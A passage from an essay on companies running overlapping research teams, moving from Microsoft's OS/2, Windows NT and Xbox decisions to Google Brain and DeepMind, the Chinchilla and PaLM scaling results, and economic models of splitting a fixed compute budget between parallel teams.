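Microsoft paid for its overlapping teams out of very large software profits, and it tolerated overlap for longer than IBM did. In 1985 it agreed with IBM to develop OS/2, an operating system meant to replace MS-DOS, which ran on most personal computers. It also kept a team on Windows, which was then a graphical layer on top of MS-DOS. IBM had a say in OS/2 but not in Windows, so Microsoft could not cancel or redirect both projects as it liked.

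Customers decided between the two systems. Windows 3.0, released in May 1990, ran on cheaper computers than OS/2, worked with the MS-DOS programs people already had, and sold far better. Microsoft moved its effort to Windows, the partnership broke down and IBM continued with OS/2 alone. Microsoft had been careful to keep a stake in the winning product, but it is hard to say how much of that was foresight, since its leaders had spent years publicly telling software developers that OS/2 was the future.

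Some of the losing side's work survived. In 1988 Microsoft hired Dave Cutler from Digital Equipment Corporation to write a more robust operating system, intended as a later version of OS/2. After Windows 3.0 sold well, his team changed the system so that programmers could write programs for it as they did for Windows, and Microsoft released it in 1993 as Windows NT.

Microsoft then had two Windows lines for eight years. NT was more reliable and secure, but it needed more memory than most home computers had. The consumer line, which included Windows 95 and Windows 98, still relied on MS-DOS, ran on cheap computers and worked better with old games and equipment. The two lines shared much of their programming interface, so a developer could often write one program for both. In 2001 Windows XP moved home and business users onto the NT foundation, and Microsoft retired the MS-DOS line. It had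 hoped to do this sooner, and released Windows Me on the old foundation in the meantime.

Microsoft's NT and consumer Windows teams were hardly parallel in 1993, because even a perfect NT would have needed more memory than home computers had. As memory got cheaper, that stopped being true, and two products for different customers slowly became two attempts at the same product. Microsoft could take its time merging them partly because neither faced a strong competitor in the consumer market.

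Microsoft chose much faster when designing its first games console. In 1999 two groups inside the company had competing proposals. The developers of DirectX, the software that lets Windows games use graphics hardware, wanted something close to a PC, with a hard disk and standard components. The other group came largely from WebTV, a company Microsoft had bought in 1997, whose engineers had experience making cheap consumer electronics. They wanted a simpler purpose-built machine. Both groups were responding to Sony, whose PlayStation 2 threatened to put a rival's computer in the living room.

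Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief executive, backed the DirectX group that same year, while both projects were still mostly plans and prototypes. The Xbox went on sale in November 2001. It was less like a PC than its inventors first wanted, since it ran only games and used a stripped-down operating system in place of ordinary Windows. Microsoft lost little by choosing early, and it kept some WebTV engineers whose skills it later needed for the Xbox's successor, the Xbox 360.

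### When overlapping units last

In two papers, management researchers Julian Birkinshaw of London Business School and his colleague Mats Lingblad try to explain why some overlap between teams lasts and some doesn't, and offer a way to classify the cases.

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Intra-Organisational Competition*, Lingblad and Birkinshaw (2001) argued that when a firm doesn't know what its environment will demand, its units try different things, and some of them compete until the firm's internal selection ends the competition. They related the amount of competition to the uncertainty of the environment, the cost of duplication and how far the firm decentralises its decisions. Uncertainty and decentralisation would presumably encourage overlap, and expensive duplication would discourage it.

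Units compete inside a firm when their charters, the sets of products, markets or tasks they are responsible for, overlap. In *Intrafirm Competition and Charter Evolution in the Multibusiness Firm*, Birkinshaw and Lingblad (2005) distinguished two forms of overlap. In the first, which they call coexistence, charters are fairly fixed. The firm keeps overlapping units because they cover different parts of the market and because it can spread shared resources over several products. In the second, which they call a dynamic community, charters change often, and the overlapping units give the firm options while its environment is changing.

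If that is right, coexistence should end when the units' markets merge or when sharing stops saving money. A dynamic community should end when the firm has learned which option it wants, or when keeping them all open becomes too expensive. The table shows what happened in the clearest cases.

| Rival efforts | What they shared | How long they overlapped | Who chose | What became of the losing side |
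|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two transistors at Bell Labs | A budget and a supervisor | About three years | Shockley, because his managers wouldn't intervene | Bardeen left, Brattain moved to another group |
| IBM's 8000 series and a single compatible line | An employer, but no common design | A few months | The Corporate Management Committee | Brooks ran the new line |
| Consumer Windows and Windows NT | Much of the interface for programs | Eight years | Microsoft's managers, once home computers could run NT | Microsoft retired the consumer line |
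| Two Xbox proposals | Very little | Less than a year | Gates | Some engineers worked on the next console |

Consumer Windows and NT are a clear example of coexistence. They had different customers but shared an interface, and Microsoft merged them once their customers were using mostly similar computers. The Xbox proposals look like a small, short-lived dynamic community. Microsoft was entering an unfamiliar market with two different ideas of what to build, and Gates ended one proposal before it became expensive to continue both.

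IBM fits the framework less neatly. Each division had a fixed price range, so the divisions ought to count as coexisting. The arrangement broke down because customers outgrew their price range and wanted to keep their programs when they moved to more expensive computers. The framework can accommodate this, since the market segments had merged. But the savings from sharing resources, which are supposed to sustain coexisting units, were the main argument for abolishing the separate designs. IBM could have shared software across all its computers only if it stopped letting each division design its own. Savings from sharing can therefore support overlapping units or lead to their elimination, depending on whether the units can share resources while remaining different. Windows and NT could do so to a large extent, but the 8000 and the 1401 could not.

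The 2001 model fits IBM's case well on decentralisation. IBM's divisions overlapped because the company had given them freedom, and it ended the overlap by taking some of that freedom back. Amdahl, the chief architect, reported to Brooks, who reported to Evans, and the laboratories had to follow the common design.

The framework barely applies to the transistor, because Birkinshaw and Lingblad were writing about units with overlapping charters, and Shockley, Bardeen and Brattain belonged to the same unit. Its idea that competition lasts until one side is selected does fit, but the example is discouraging. Bell Labs' managers declined to choose, so the conflict lasted until one of the people in it left.

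These famous cases are easy to label because their endings are known. It would be harder to classify two overlapping units in advance and predict when their owner will merge them. There are too few cases, and the categories are too imprecise, to do that. A manager at IBM in 1960 could reasonably have said that the divisions had separate markets and would coexist indefinitely.

Microsoft's decisions fit the claim that strong outside rivals force an owner to give up a second team. It chose between its Xbox proposals within a year, when Sony was ahead of it, but took eight years over Windows, where it was dominant. IBM fits the claim poorly, because it also dominated its market but consolidated almost two years before Honeywell announced the 200. The amount of money at stake also differed in every case, and a few console proposals are much cheaper to compare than two operating systems. Competition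 may well have made Microsoft faster, but IBM's history is a good reason to look for internal costs before crediting a merger to outside pressure.

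## Google Brain and DeepMind as separate labs, 2014–2022

Google Brain and DeepMind hired different kinds of people and had leaders with different goals. In the spring of 2022, each lab published a large language model, about a week apart, and their training recipes conflicted.

### One lab grown, one lab bought

Jeff Dean first worked on neural networks in 1990, when he wrote an undergraduate thesis on training them with a 32-processor computer. On the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, he recalled thinking that 32 processors would be plenty. Neural networks turned out to need about a million times more computing power, which became available around 2010. He returned to them at Google in late 2011, and that work grew into Google Brain.

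Google was already using much simpler language models by then. In 2007 its translation team won a government contest with a system that needed 12 hours to translate a sentence. The system relied on counts of five-word sequences in two trillion words of web text, which it looked up on disk. Dean spent two or three months helping the team spread the counts across the memory of 200 machines, which cut the time to about a tenth of a second. Other Google products then began to use language models. Brain attracted people who already knew Google well, including Noam Shazeer, who had left the company. In 2012 he came back to have lunch with his wife, happened to sit near the Brain team and joined it. Five years later he co-invented the transformer.

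According to *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine feature, Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the sale to Google, and the terms allowed DeepMind to operate as a separate entity. The feature puts the price at $600m, while other reports gave £400m, which was worth roughly $660m in January 2014. Google did not announce a figure, but either price was a large sum for a company with almost nothing to sell.

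Hassabis cared about DeepMind's separation partly because of his own ambitions. A reviewer of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, considers it an important theme of the book that Hassabis sees himself as a pure scientist who wants to understand reality better than Newton or Einstein did. The reviewer thinks he also wants to play a pivotal part in the arrival of powerful AI, and that the two aims are in tension.

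Brain answered ultimately to Dean, and DeepMind to its chief executive, Hassabis. A former senior engineer interviewed by WIRED and quoted in 94040's *Google* said that Dean let people do their own thing, while DeepMind "felt like an army, highly efficient under a single general". In practice, only the head of Alphabet had authority over both labs. Anyone lower down who noticed the labs starting to overlap could complain but could not choose between them.

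### DeepMind's talks about independence

DeepMind's managers negotiated for more independence from Google than the 2014 terms gave them. They proposed a non-profit structure, which Google turned down, and a partial spin-out. Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

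A partial spin-out would also have ended the overlap, by turning one of the two labs into something closer to an outside company in which Alphabet held a stake. Alphabet chose to keep both. It made that choice 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the refusal can't have been a reaction to ChatGPT, and it supports the view that Alphabet wanted control over DeepMind for its own sake. (OpenAI had released GPT-3, its first really large language model, in 2020, so there was already some competition.)

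Alphabet, though, kept DeepMind as a separate lab for another two years after the refusal, so it would be a mistake to read the refusal as the first step of the merger. If control had been the whole motive, 2021 would have been a natural time to merge the labs.

### How Brain shared out its chips

Researchers at Brain had to bargain for compute, a system David Luan described in 2024 on the Latent Space podcast episode *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*. Luan had run engineering at OpenAI, then spent about a year leading Google's language-model work and helping to lead Brain. He started his own company, Adept, in January 2022.

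He called the system the Brain Credit Marketplace. Every researcher received credits to spend on chips, at a price that depended on supply and demand. This works well for many small projects, but a researcher who wanted to run a very large job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to do their own work. If each of 19 colleagues is 90% likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that all agree is 0.9^19, or about 14%. Real colleagues influence one another, and a famous researcher can offer them a share of the recognition, so the true odds may have been better. Still, a system that gives everyone a small share of the chips will rarely produce a very large job unless somebody can overrule it.

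Luan thought Google should have given Shazeer half of its AI chips. While OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, Luan woke up stressed every day because Shazeer, who had been talking about trillion-parameter models since 2017, seemed likely to get there first with Google's far larger resources. Luan compared a research leader's job to managing a portfolio, in which the leader moves chips and people towards ideas that are working and ends some of the others. OpenAI's leaders continuously selected among ideas in this way within a single lab, but Luan said Google did not do this when he was there.

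His account deserves some skepticism. He helped build the lab that won and then ran the Google effort that was short of chips, and his account makes him look good in both roles. He also says that small groups of friends writing papers dominated the period from 2012 to 2017, which is how Google produced the transformer. If Brain had given half its chips to one person in 2015, it might well have chosen the wrong person. The quotas became a serious handicap only once researchers had good reason to think that one large run would beat many small ones.

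In 2026 a host of Latent Space put Luan's explanation to Dean, who said he would "somewhat agree". Dean also complained about the number of separate projects. Brain and other parts of Google Research were working on language models, other groups in both were working on multimodal models, and DeepMind had Chinchilla and Flamingo. Dean thought this divided the company's best people as well as its compute, and he wrote his memo to end it.

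The two complaints need different remedies. A lab can abolish quotas without merging, and DeepMind was not why Brain's researchers had to haggle over credits. Most of the projects Dean listed were on his own side of the company. Google's failure to build GPT-3 first is therefore mainly evidence about how Brain was run, and only weak evidence about the drawbacks of owning two labs.

DeepMind also had difficulty with large projects, because its researchers were building academic careers. A former DeepMind researcher, in an early 2023 interview quoted by 94040, said the lab had mostly hired elite academics who wanted to build a publication record. Promotion depended on being the first or last author of a paper, so only two people could get proper credit, and researchers formed teams of two or three to work on speculative ideas. Projects with 50 people were unheard of until shortly before this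 researcher left, when large language models changed that. OpenAI had at first copied DeepMind by hiring star researchers, but nearly all of them left within about a year. It then hired strong engineers, many of whom had never published an AI paper, and gave researchers and engineers the same job title.

This is one anonymous person's memory, but it fits what Luan said about Brain. Both labs were bad at putting many people on one project, Brain because of its credits and DeepMind because of its authorship rules. Having two labs therefore gave their owner much less protection against this weakness than it might have expected.

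### The models each lab published

Both labs eventually trained very large models. The table lists the main ones they published between December 2021 and April 2022. DeepMind developed its models separately from the Google Research teams, which were centred on Brain.

| Model | Lab | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
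| LaMDA | Brain and Google Research | January 2022 | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| PaLM | Brain and Google Research | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |
| Flamingo | DeepMind | April 2022 | 80 billion | Not comparable (images, video and text) | – |

Google built LaMDA for conversation and had shown an early version in May 2021. Gopher and PaLM were general language models. Flamingo answered questions about pictures and videos. DeepMind built it by freezing the parameters of the trained Chinchilla model and adding about 10 billion new ones to handle the images.

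Gopher, LaMDA and PaLM differ a lot in size, but each was trained on between one and one and a half tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, a quarter of Gopher's size, was trained on 20 tokens per parameter using about as much compute as Gopher.

Brain also pursued mixture-of-experts models, a design that DeepMind's researchers doubted. In these models, each token passes through only a small part of the network, so the number of parameters can grow without a matching increase in compute. Brain's Switch Transformer and Google's GLaM both had over a trillion parameters. A 2022 study led by DeepMind's Aidan Clark found that the benefit of adding experts shrank as models grew. Clark's colleagues on Chinchilla then pointed out that the study had used the same number of training tokens for every model, which might have hidden part of the benefit. Google later used the design in Gemini, so it benefited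 from having a second lab that didn't share DeepMind's doubts.

### What Chinchilla showed

A training run needs roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A lab with a fixed computing budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used small experiments to estimate the best balance. They advised a lab with ten times the compute to make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers built larger and larger models, and many kept training on about 300 billion tokens.

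At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues checked this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by training more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, and estimated the best balance of model size and training length in several ways. In one analysis, they trained each size of model for four different lengths and noted which had the lowest loss at every level of compute. In another, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. For each budget, loss was clearly lowest at an intermediate size and higher for smaller or larger models.

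They also fitted a formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can predict text completely. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more tokens. For a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, where making the model 1% larger would help as much as giving it 1% more text. The best model size therefore grows in proportion to compute raised to the power β/(α + β).

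In the three analyses, the best model size grows in proportion to training compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Model size and training data should therefore grow at about the same rate, so a lab with ten times the compute should roughly triple both.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement with Kaplan to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Developers normally lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's group used a schedule set for the same number of tokens in every run, and judged shorter training by the loss partway through. The learning rate is still high at that point, so the model does worse than one trained on a schedule set for a short run. This biased the results towards larger models. Many of Kaplan's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters.

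DeepMind then tested its conclusion by training Chinchilla with as much compute as it had used for Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. Because it was smaller, it also needed much less compute to run.

This is fairly good evidence that small experiments can guide a large run. Gopher's compute budget was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets, and the prediction was still right in direction, though less exact about size. The fitted formula put the best model for that budget at 40 billion parameters, well below the 70 billion that DeepMind chose. But Kaplan's misleading advice also came from small experiments, so an owner who relied on them in 2020 would have saved money on testing but trained a model of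 the wrong size.

### What the second lab was worth

PaLM's ratio of parameters to training tokens was close to the one that the Chinchilla study had just found inefficient. Estimated at six operations per parameter per training token, PaLM's training took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, more than four times as many as Chinchilla's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb from the Chinchilla study as about 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, the same amount of computation would have trained a model of about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens. PaLM was nearly four times that size and was trained on about a quarter as much text. It scored 69.3% on MMLU, less than two points above Chinchilla, although one test is a narrow basis for comparing them.

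Chinchilla is a weaker case for parallel teams than it first appears. Google had two recipes for the same kind of model and found out which was better, but Chinchilla corrected Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, and DeepMind would have had the same reason to run the test if Brain had not existed. This is closer to Scherer's plan of trying things one after another than to Nelson's simultaneous prototypes. The best argument for the second lab is that DeepMind could spend a large budget on a recipe that contradicted the prevailing advice without asking the people building PaLM. A merged lab planning one big run might have allowed it anyway, or might have put every chip into PaLM.

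The finding also came too late for PaLM. Google published PaLM about a week after the Chinchilla paper, long after the training run had ended. It isn't clear when PaLM's developers first heard about DeepMind's result, or whether they could have changed course with earlier notice. The Chinchilla paper's table of five of the largest language models of the day gives a small hint about how much the labs told each other. It includes Google's LaMDA but not PaLM, which would have been the largest. Hoffmann and colleagues may not have known about PaLM, or they may have been keeping it secret until Google announced it.

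Google did use the finding in its next generation of models, PaLM 2, which it released in May 2023, three weeks after announcing the merger. PaLM 2's developers had repeated the scaling experiments with more compute and, like DeepMind, found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. The largest PaLM 2 model was much smaller than PaLM but took more compute to train, so it must have processed far more text.

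By then, however, Google had no exclusive claim to the idea, because DeepMind had published it. Meta had applied it before Google Brain did. Its LLaMA models, released in February 2023, included a 65-billion-parameter version trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, almost exactly Chinchilla's proportions. A second lab is worth much less to its owner when rivals learn its results at the same time as colleagues, which is roughly what happened with this discovery.

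The exact ratio didn't last long either. Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget, but it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, so a developer who expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller model for longer. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times what the rule suggests, and OLMo-7B's developers used 17.5 times as many tokens as the rule suggests. The broader finding that models like PaLM had been trained on too little text held up.

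The drawbacks of having two labs are harder to measure than the benefits, but the final training runs can at least be compared. The four language models in the table took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations in total, two-thirds of them for PaLM, so pooling everything would have increased PaLM's compute by only about half. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, PaLM's loss was about 0.23 above the unavoidable minimum E. Using the pooled compute to train PaLM for longer would have reduced that gap to about 0.21, while using PaLM's original compute with Chinchilla's ratio of parameters to training tokens would have reduced it to about 0.20.

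By this estimate, the better recipe was worth more than all the compute in the other three runs. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates the formula far beyond the models used to derive it and doesn't account for differences in data. It also excludes failed runs, small experiments and the labs' work outside language models, which together probably used much more compute than the final runs. But it suggests that splitting chips between Brain and DeepMind hurt PaLM less than the choice of its proportions did.

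The two labs duplicated some engineering work. They shared the most expensive parts, since both trained on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and both used JAX, a Google library for fast numerical computing. But DeepMind built its language models with its own library, Haiku, while PaLM's developers used a different codebase, T5X, and Pathways, a Google system that coordinated thousands of chips. Each lab needed its own specialists to debug its code. Luan told Latent Space that much of the difference between labs in large-scale training comes from knowledge that people gain only by working at that scale and seldom publish. If he is right, the two labs were separately learning the lessons that were hardest to pass on in a paper.

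Some staff moved between the labs, which must have helped. Oriol Vinyals worked with Dean in 2014 on distillation, a method of training a small model to imitate a larger one, and eight years later he was an author of the Chinchilla paper, DeepMind's most important on language models. Others became colleagues outside Google. Erich Elsen, another of the paper's 22 authors, co-founded the start-up Adept with Luan, who had been a leader of Brain's language-model work.

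Owning two labs did not make Google less cautious about releasing a chatbot. Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, said in an interview summarised by 94040 that the model's answers fell far short of the standard Google expected of its search engine. Executives worried about embarrassing or dangerous replies, and doubted that people would want a chatbot that often made things up. Google presented LaMDA in 2021 and an improved version in 2022, and by the spring of 2022 it had strong language models from both labs. It did not release a chatbot to the general public until March 2023, nearly four months after OpenAI did. A third lab would not have changed much, because its model would have needed approval from the same executives.

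## How a fixed compute budget changes the calculation

When the Air Force in Nelson's example orders a second prototype, it spends another $10m and the engineers on the first prototype lose nothing. A company with two AI labs usually can't give one lab more chips without taking them from the other, because new chips take time to arrive.

The pool of chips isn't completely fixed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so even OpenAI could in principle rent far more. Money also limits how much a lab can use. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $4.1bn on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7bn. Alphabet is rich enough to enlarge its pool, but it still has to decide whether to give it to one team or split it between two.

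### How far a smaller team falls behind

Suppose that the compute available to a frontier lab grows g-fold each year, and that a team always gets a share s of it. The team matches the compute that an undivided team has today after t years, when s × g^t = 1. The delay is therefore

t = ln(1/s) / ln(g)

If compute grows fivefold a year, a team with half the pool trails a team with all of it by ln 2 / ln 5 years, or a little over five months. A team with a third of the pool trails by about eight months. If the company splits the pool 90 to 10, the larger team loses only three and a half weeks, but the smaller one trails by 17 months and is effectively no longer a frontier team.

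A team with half the compute faces a shorter delay when compute grows faster. If compute doubles every six months, the delay is six months. Growth may slow soon. According to Epoch AI, frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months probably aren't worthwhile, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing replaced that third of the growth, the delay would rise from about five months to nearly eight. Developers could avoid this by adding chips faster.

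The formula measures compute, which is only part of what makes a model good, and a team with half the chips might have a better training recipe. It could also train for six months instead of three, although that would leave less compute for its next model.

### Two half-size teams against one

A simple rule weighs the lost compute against the chance of a better recipe. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the quantities in it well. Suppose that each doubling of compute adds a to a model's quality. Splitting the pool in half then costs each team a. In return, the owner keeps the better of two models. If recipes vary with standard deviation σ, and the two teams' results have correlation ρ, the better model is on average σ√((1 − ρ)/π) above the mean, so two half-size teams beat one full-size team, on average, only if

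σ√((1 − ρ)/π) > a

The left-hand side is half the average quality gap between the two models, so that gap has to be larger than the gain from two doublings.

Suppose that in a young field nobody knows the right recipe and two labs disagree about it. Each doubling of compute adds 3 points on some test, recipes vary by 8 points, and the correlation between the teams' results is 0.2. Choosing the better model adds 8 × √(0.8/π), or about 4.0 points. Splitting the compute equally loses 3 points, so two teams do about 1 point better than one. In a more mature field, where recipes vary by 4 points and the correlation is 0.6, choosing adds only 1.4 points, so the owner should give all the chips to one team.

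Dividing the compute pool among more than two teams adds little. In the young field, three teams would be 1.3 points ahead of a single team, and four teams would be 1.4 points ahead. Under this rule, if two half-size teams do worse than one team, three or more smaller teams also do worse.

PaLM and Chinchilla provide a rough example. The Chinchilla formula predicts that a model trained with all of PaLM's compute would have a loss 0.23 above the minimum with PaLM's ratio of parameters to training data, and 0.20 above it with Chinchilla's. With Chinchilla's ratio and half the compute, the figure is about 0.22. Splitting PaLM's chips between the two ratios would therefore have achieved 0.22, almost exactly the average result of picking one ratio at random and giving it every chip. In 2021 the prevailing advice favoured ratios like PaLM's, so an undivided lab would probably have chosen the worse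 one, which makes splitting slightly better. But this was one of the field's largest known mistakes of this kind, and even then a second half-size team would have brought only a small benefit.

The rule treats quality as a matter of degree, but a project may simply succeed or fail. *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity* (Farrell, Gilbert and Katz, 2002) works out how a firm should divide a fixed research budget among such projects. The answer depends on the proportion by which each extra unit of effort reduces a project's chance of failure. If that proportion falls as effort grows, the firm should spread its effort equally over several projects, with the fixed cost of starting each one limiting how many it runs. If the proportion rises, the firm should run only one.

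If a team with half the compute budget has a 40% chance of reaching the frontier, two such teams have a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, provided that their chances are independent. A single team with the whole budget is better only if its chance exceeds 64%. But a frontier model may need more compute than half the budget provides. If each half-budget team has only a 10% chance, the two together have a 19% chance, and a single team with the whole budget and a 50% chance is far better. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, similarly argued that parallel research needn't be wasteful unless the gains from concentrating effort outweigh the gains from variety.

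### Most of the compute goes to experiments

The calculation so far has wrongly treated a lab's whole budget as a single training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the runs that produced released models accounted for 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

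For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total compute spending from the documents both published before listing in Hong Kong. They then estimated the cost of each released model from the computation it needed, the price of renting chips and how efficiently the chips ran. One video model accounted for about 40% of MiniMax's training total, and without it MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of the arithmetic is probably higher. The sample is only three companies, but the result was similar even though OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others.

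If Alphabet's budget looks anything like this, a second full-size final run would take about a tenth of its research compute. Alphabet could make room for it by cutting everything else by about a ninth, without shrinking either run. The two-team rule therefore overstates how much a second final run would strain the budget. It describes two separate labs much better, because each also runs its own experiments. Most of a second lab's compute goes to searching for a recipe, where two labs can most easily duplicate work.

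*Research Joint Ventures* (Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler, 2024) models this kind of waste. In the model, two firms with limited budgets choose among many approaches, only one of which works, and neither knows which. Working separately, the firms often pay for the same approaches. If they pool their research, they can drop the duplicates and use the savings to try approaches that neither would have tried alone. The chance of success can then rise even while total spending falls. This happens when borrowing is expensive or the firms don't compete very hard for customers. Otherwise they may keep the savings and try fewer approaches.

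Brunner and colleagues note that the budget in their model could also represent researchers' time or a laboratory's capacity, so their argument applies fairly well to chips. It favours coordinating two labs' experiments, a smaller step than merging the labs. In the model, a joint venture often does as much for innovation as a full merger. An owner could in principle keep two labs and make them share one list of experiments, but that would reduce their independence, which is much of the reason for having two.

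The owner could instead spend the money on many small trials followed by one large run. Suppose that a full-size run costs 1 unit and that fifty trials, each a fiftieth of the size, cost 1 unit together. With 2 units, the owner can train two full-size models and keep the better one, which averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean if the recipes are independent. Or it can run the fifty trials, pick the best recipe and train it once at full size. The best of fifty independent draws averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so this second plan does better on average if trial scores correlate with full-size quality at more than 0.25, which is a weak correlation.

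Small trials must predict full-scale results more accurately if one lab's fifty recipes are variations on one idea. If those recipes share 80% of their variance, while two separate labs would have independent recipes, trial and full-scale results need a correlation of about 0.56 for the single lab to outperform the two. Small trials can also mislead, as Kaplan's did. Even so, by this arithmetic a lab usually does better if it tests many recipes in small trials and then commits its chips to one, as long as somebody has the authority to commit them. Brain's system of research credits made that difficult.

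Better methods of choosing projects also reduce the need for parallel work. In another model, Farrell and colleagues assumed that managers can't always tell good projects from hopeless ones. When the prize is large, better screening leads firms to run fewer projects in total but raises the chance that at least one succeeds. Getting better at predicting large runs from small ones should have the same effect on an owner with two labs.

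### What outside rivals change

Economists disagree about whether competition leads to more parallel research. *The Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1987) gives conditions under which the total amount of research in a market doesn't depend on how many firms there are. Suppose firms sell the same product and compete on price, so that a new technology is profitable only if a single firm has it. One more project then pays off only if it succeeds and every other project fails, no matter who owns the others. Each firm in effect applies the success formula to the whole industry. In the earlier example, where a fourth team wasn't worth its cost, the whole market supports three projects, whether one firm runs all of them or three firms run one each.

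If this is right, outside labs replace internal ones, so an owner can profitably run two teams when it faces one rival project but only one team when it faces two. Strong rivals would then make a second team unprofitable even without a limit on compute.

This result depends on demanding conditions, however. Iidaka's *A Note on the 'Invariance of Market Innovation'* (2000) disputed that it holds in a wide range of situations. Farrell and colleagues showed that it breaks down when several successful firms can all make money, either because they compete less fiercely or because they fix prices together. In their numerical example of milder competition, the total number of projects rose until there were four firms and then fell, while the number per firm never rose. AI companies seem closer to this case, since several of them earn revenue from strong models at once. Either way, more outside rivals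 mean fewer teams inside each company, or at least no more.

A firm that expects one approach to succeed still has a reason to pursue another if a patent on it would keep rivals out. Farrell and colleagues also point out that a firm may expand its research to drive up the price of scarce inputs for its competitors. AI labs seldom block one another with patents, but they compete for researchers and chips. A second lab might therefore be worth keeping partly because its people would otherwise work elsewhere.

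Other theories concern how much a firm spends on research rather than how many teams it has. Scherer (1967), in *Research and Development Resource Allocation Under Rivalry*, analysed the problem for two competing firms and then for any number. Scott and Scott (2014), in *Innovation Rivalry*, say his analysis centres on how rivalry affects the value of an innovation and the cost of developing it. A rival that might innovate first gives a firm a reason to hurry, but each additional rival leaves every firm a smaller share of the market. The traditional expectation is therefore that research spending follows an inverted U, peaking at a moderate level of competition.

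Scott and Scott tested this on research into reducing certain toxic emissions, which firms do in many industries. They found a U shape in part of their data and an inverted U in another part. In their theory, when a few large firms react to one another and rivals' research mainly reduces the value of a firm's own, each additional competitor makes every firm spend less, while total spending may rise or fall. This part of the theory is relevant to frontier AI, which has a few large firms that watch one another closely, but an emissions study can't show whether the second condition holds there. A firm that does respond to a rival by spending more may put the whole increase into one team to make it faster.

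*Risky R & D with Rivalry* (Kamien and Schwartz, 1974) separates the decision to start a project from the decision to continue it. The firm in the model doesn't know how much work the project needs or when a rival might finish first. The threat of a rival lowers the project's expected value, which can stop the firm from starting. But if the firm starts, it plans to spend increasing amounts until it finishes or a rival beats it. This result depends on the assumption that success becomes more likely with each further unit of effort; a team that grew pessimistic might spend less. If the model applies, outside competition could explain why a company never sets up a second frontier lab, but not why it closes one. This firm has only one project, though, so the model doesn't cover a company that must take chips from one team to speed up another.

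In Dasgupta and Maskin's model of how rivals choose projects, two research units compete for a prize that goes entirely to the better result. They spend too much and often take too much risk. If one unit's result will fall between 4 and 5, the other could choose a project with the same range or one that will land between 3 and 6. The average is the same, but the wider range gives it a chance to beat even its rival's best result. The two units also choose projects that are too similar. A unit that tries something unusual makes it more likely that one will succeed when the other fails, but it gets no reward for helping its rival in this way.

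A company that owns two labs profits whichever one succeeds, so it has a reason to push them towards different approaches. A second lab is worth most if it tries something that outside labs are neglecting. The owner loses this advantage if it promises the next generation of chips to whichever lab does better, because each lab then has the same reason to copy the other as two competing companies would. Competition of this kind should therefore lead to more spending but less real variety, and it strengthens the case for a second team only when the owner makes the teams differ.

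These theories of rivalry leave out the fixed pool of compute, which matters most for a company that is behind. The table shows the chance of beating a competitor's model whose quality is already known. It uses the earlier example of a young field, where doubling compute adds 3 points and recipes vary by 8, and for simplicity treats the two recipes as independent.

| Competitor's model, compared with what one full-size team would expect to produce | One full-size team beats it | At least one of two half-size teams beats it |
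|---|---|---|
| 8 points worse | 84% | 93% |
| Equal | 50% | 58% |
| 8 points better | 16% | 16% |
| 16 points better | 2.3% | 1.7% |

A second team insures a company that is ahead against a bad recipe, but a company that is far behind needs an exceptional result, and splitting its chips between two teams hurts its chances more than a second attempt helps. This gives some support to the idea that a company merges its labs when a rival pulls away, even if having two made sense before. The result assumes that outcomes follow a bell curve, in which exceptional results are very rare. If they are more common, as they are among the profits from innovations, two attempts could be better even for a company that is far behind.

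### Overlapping projects after an acquisition

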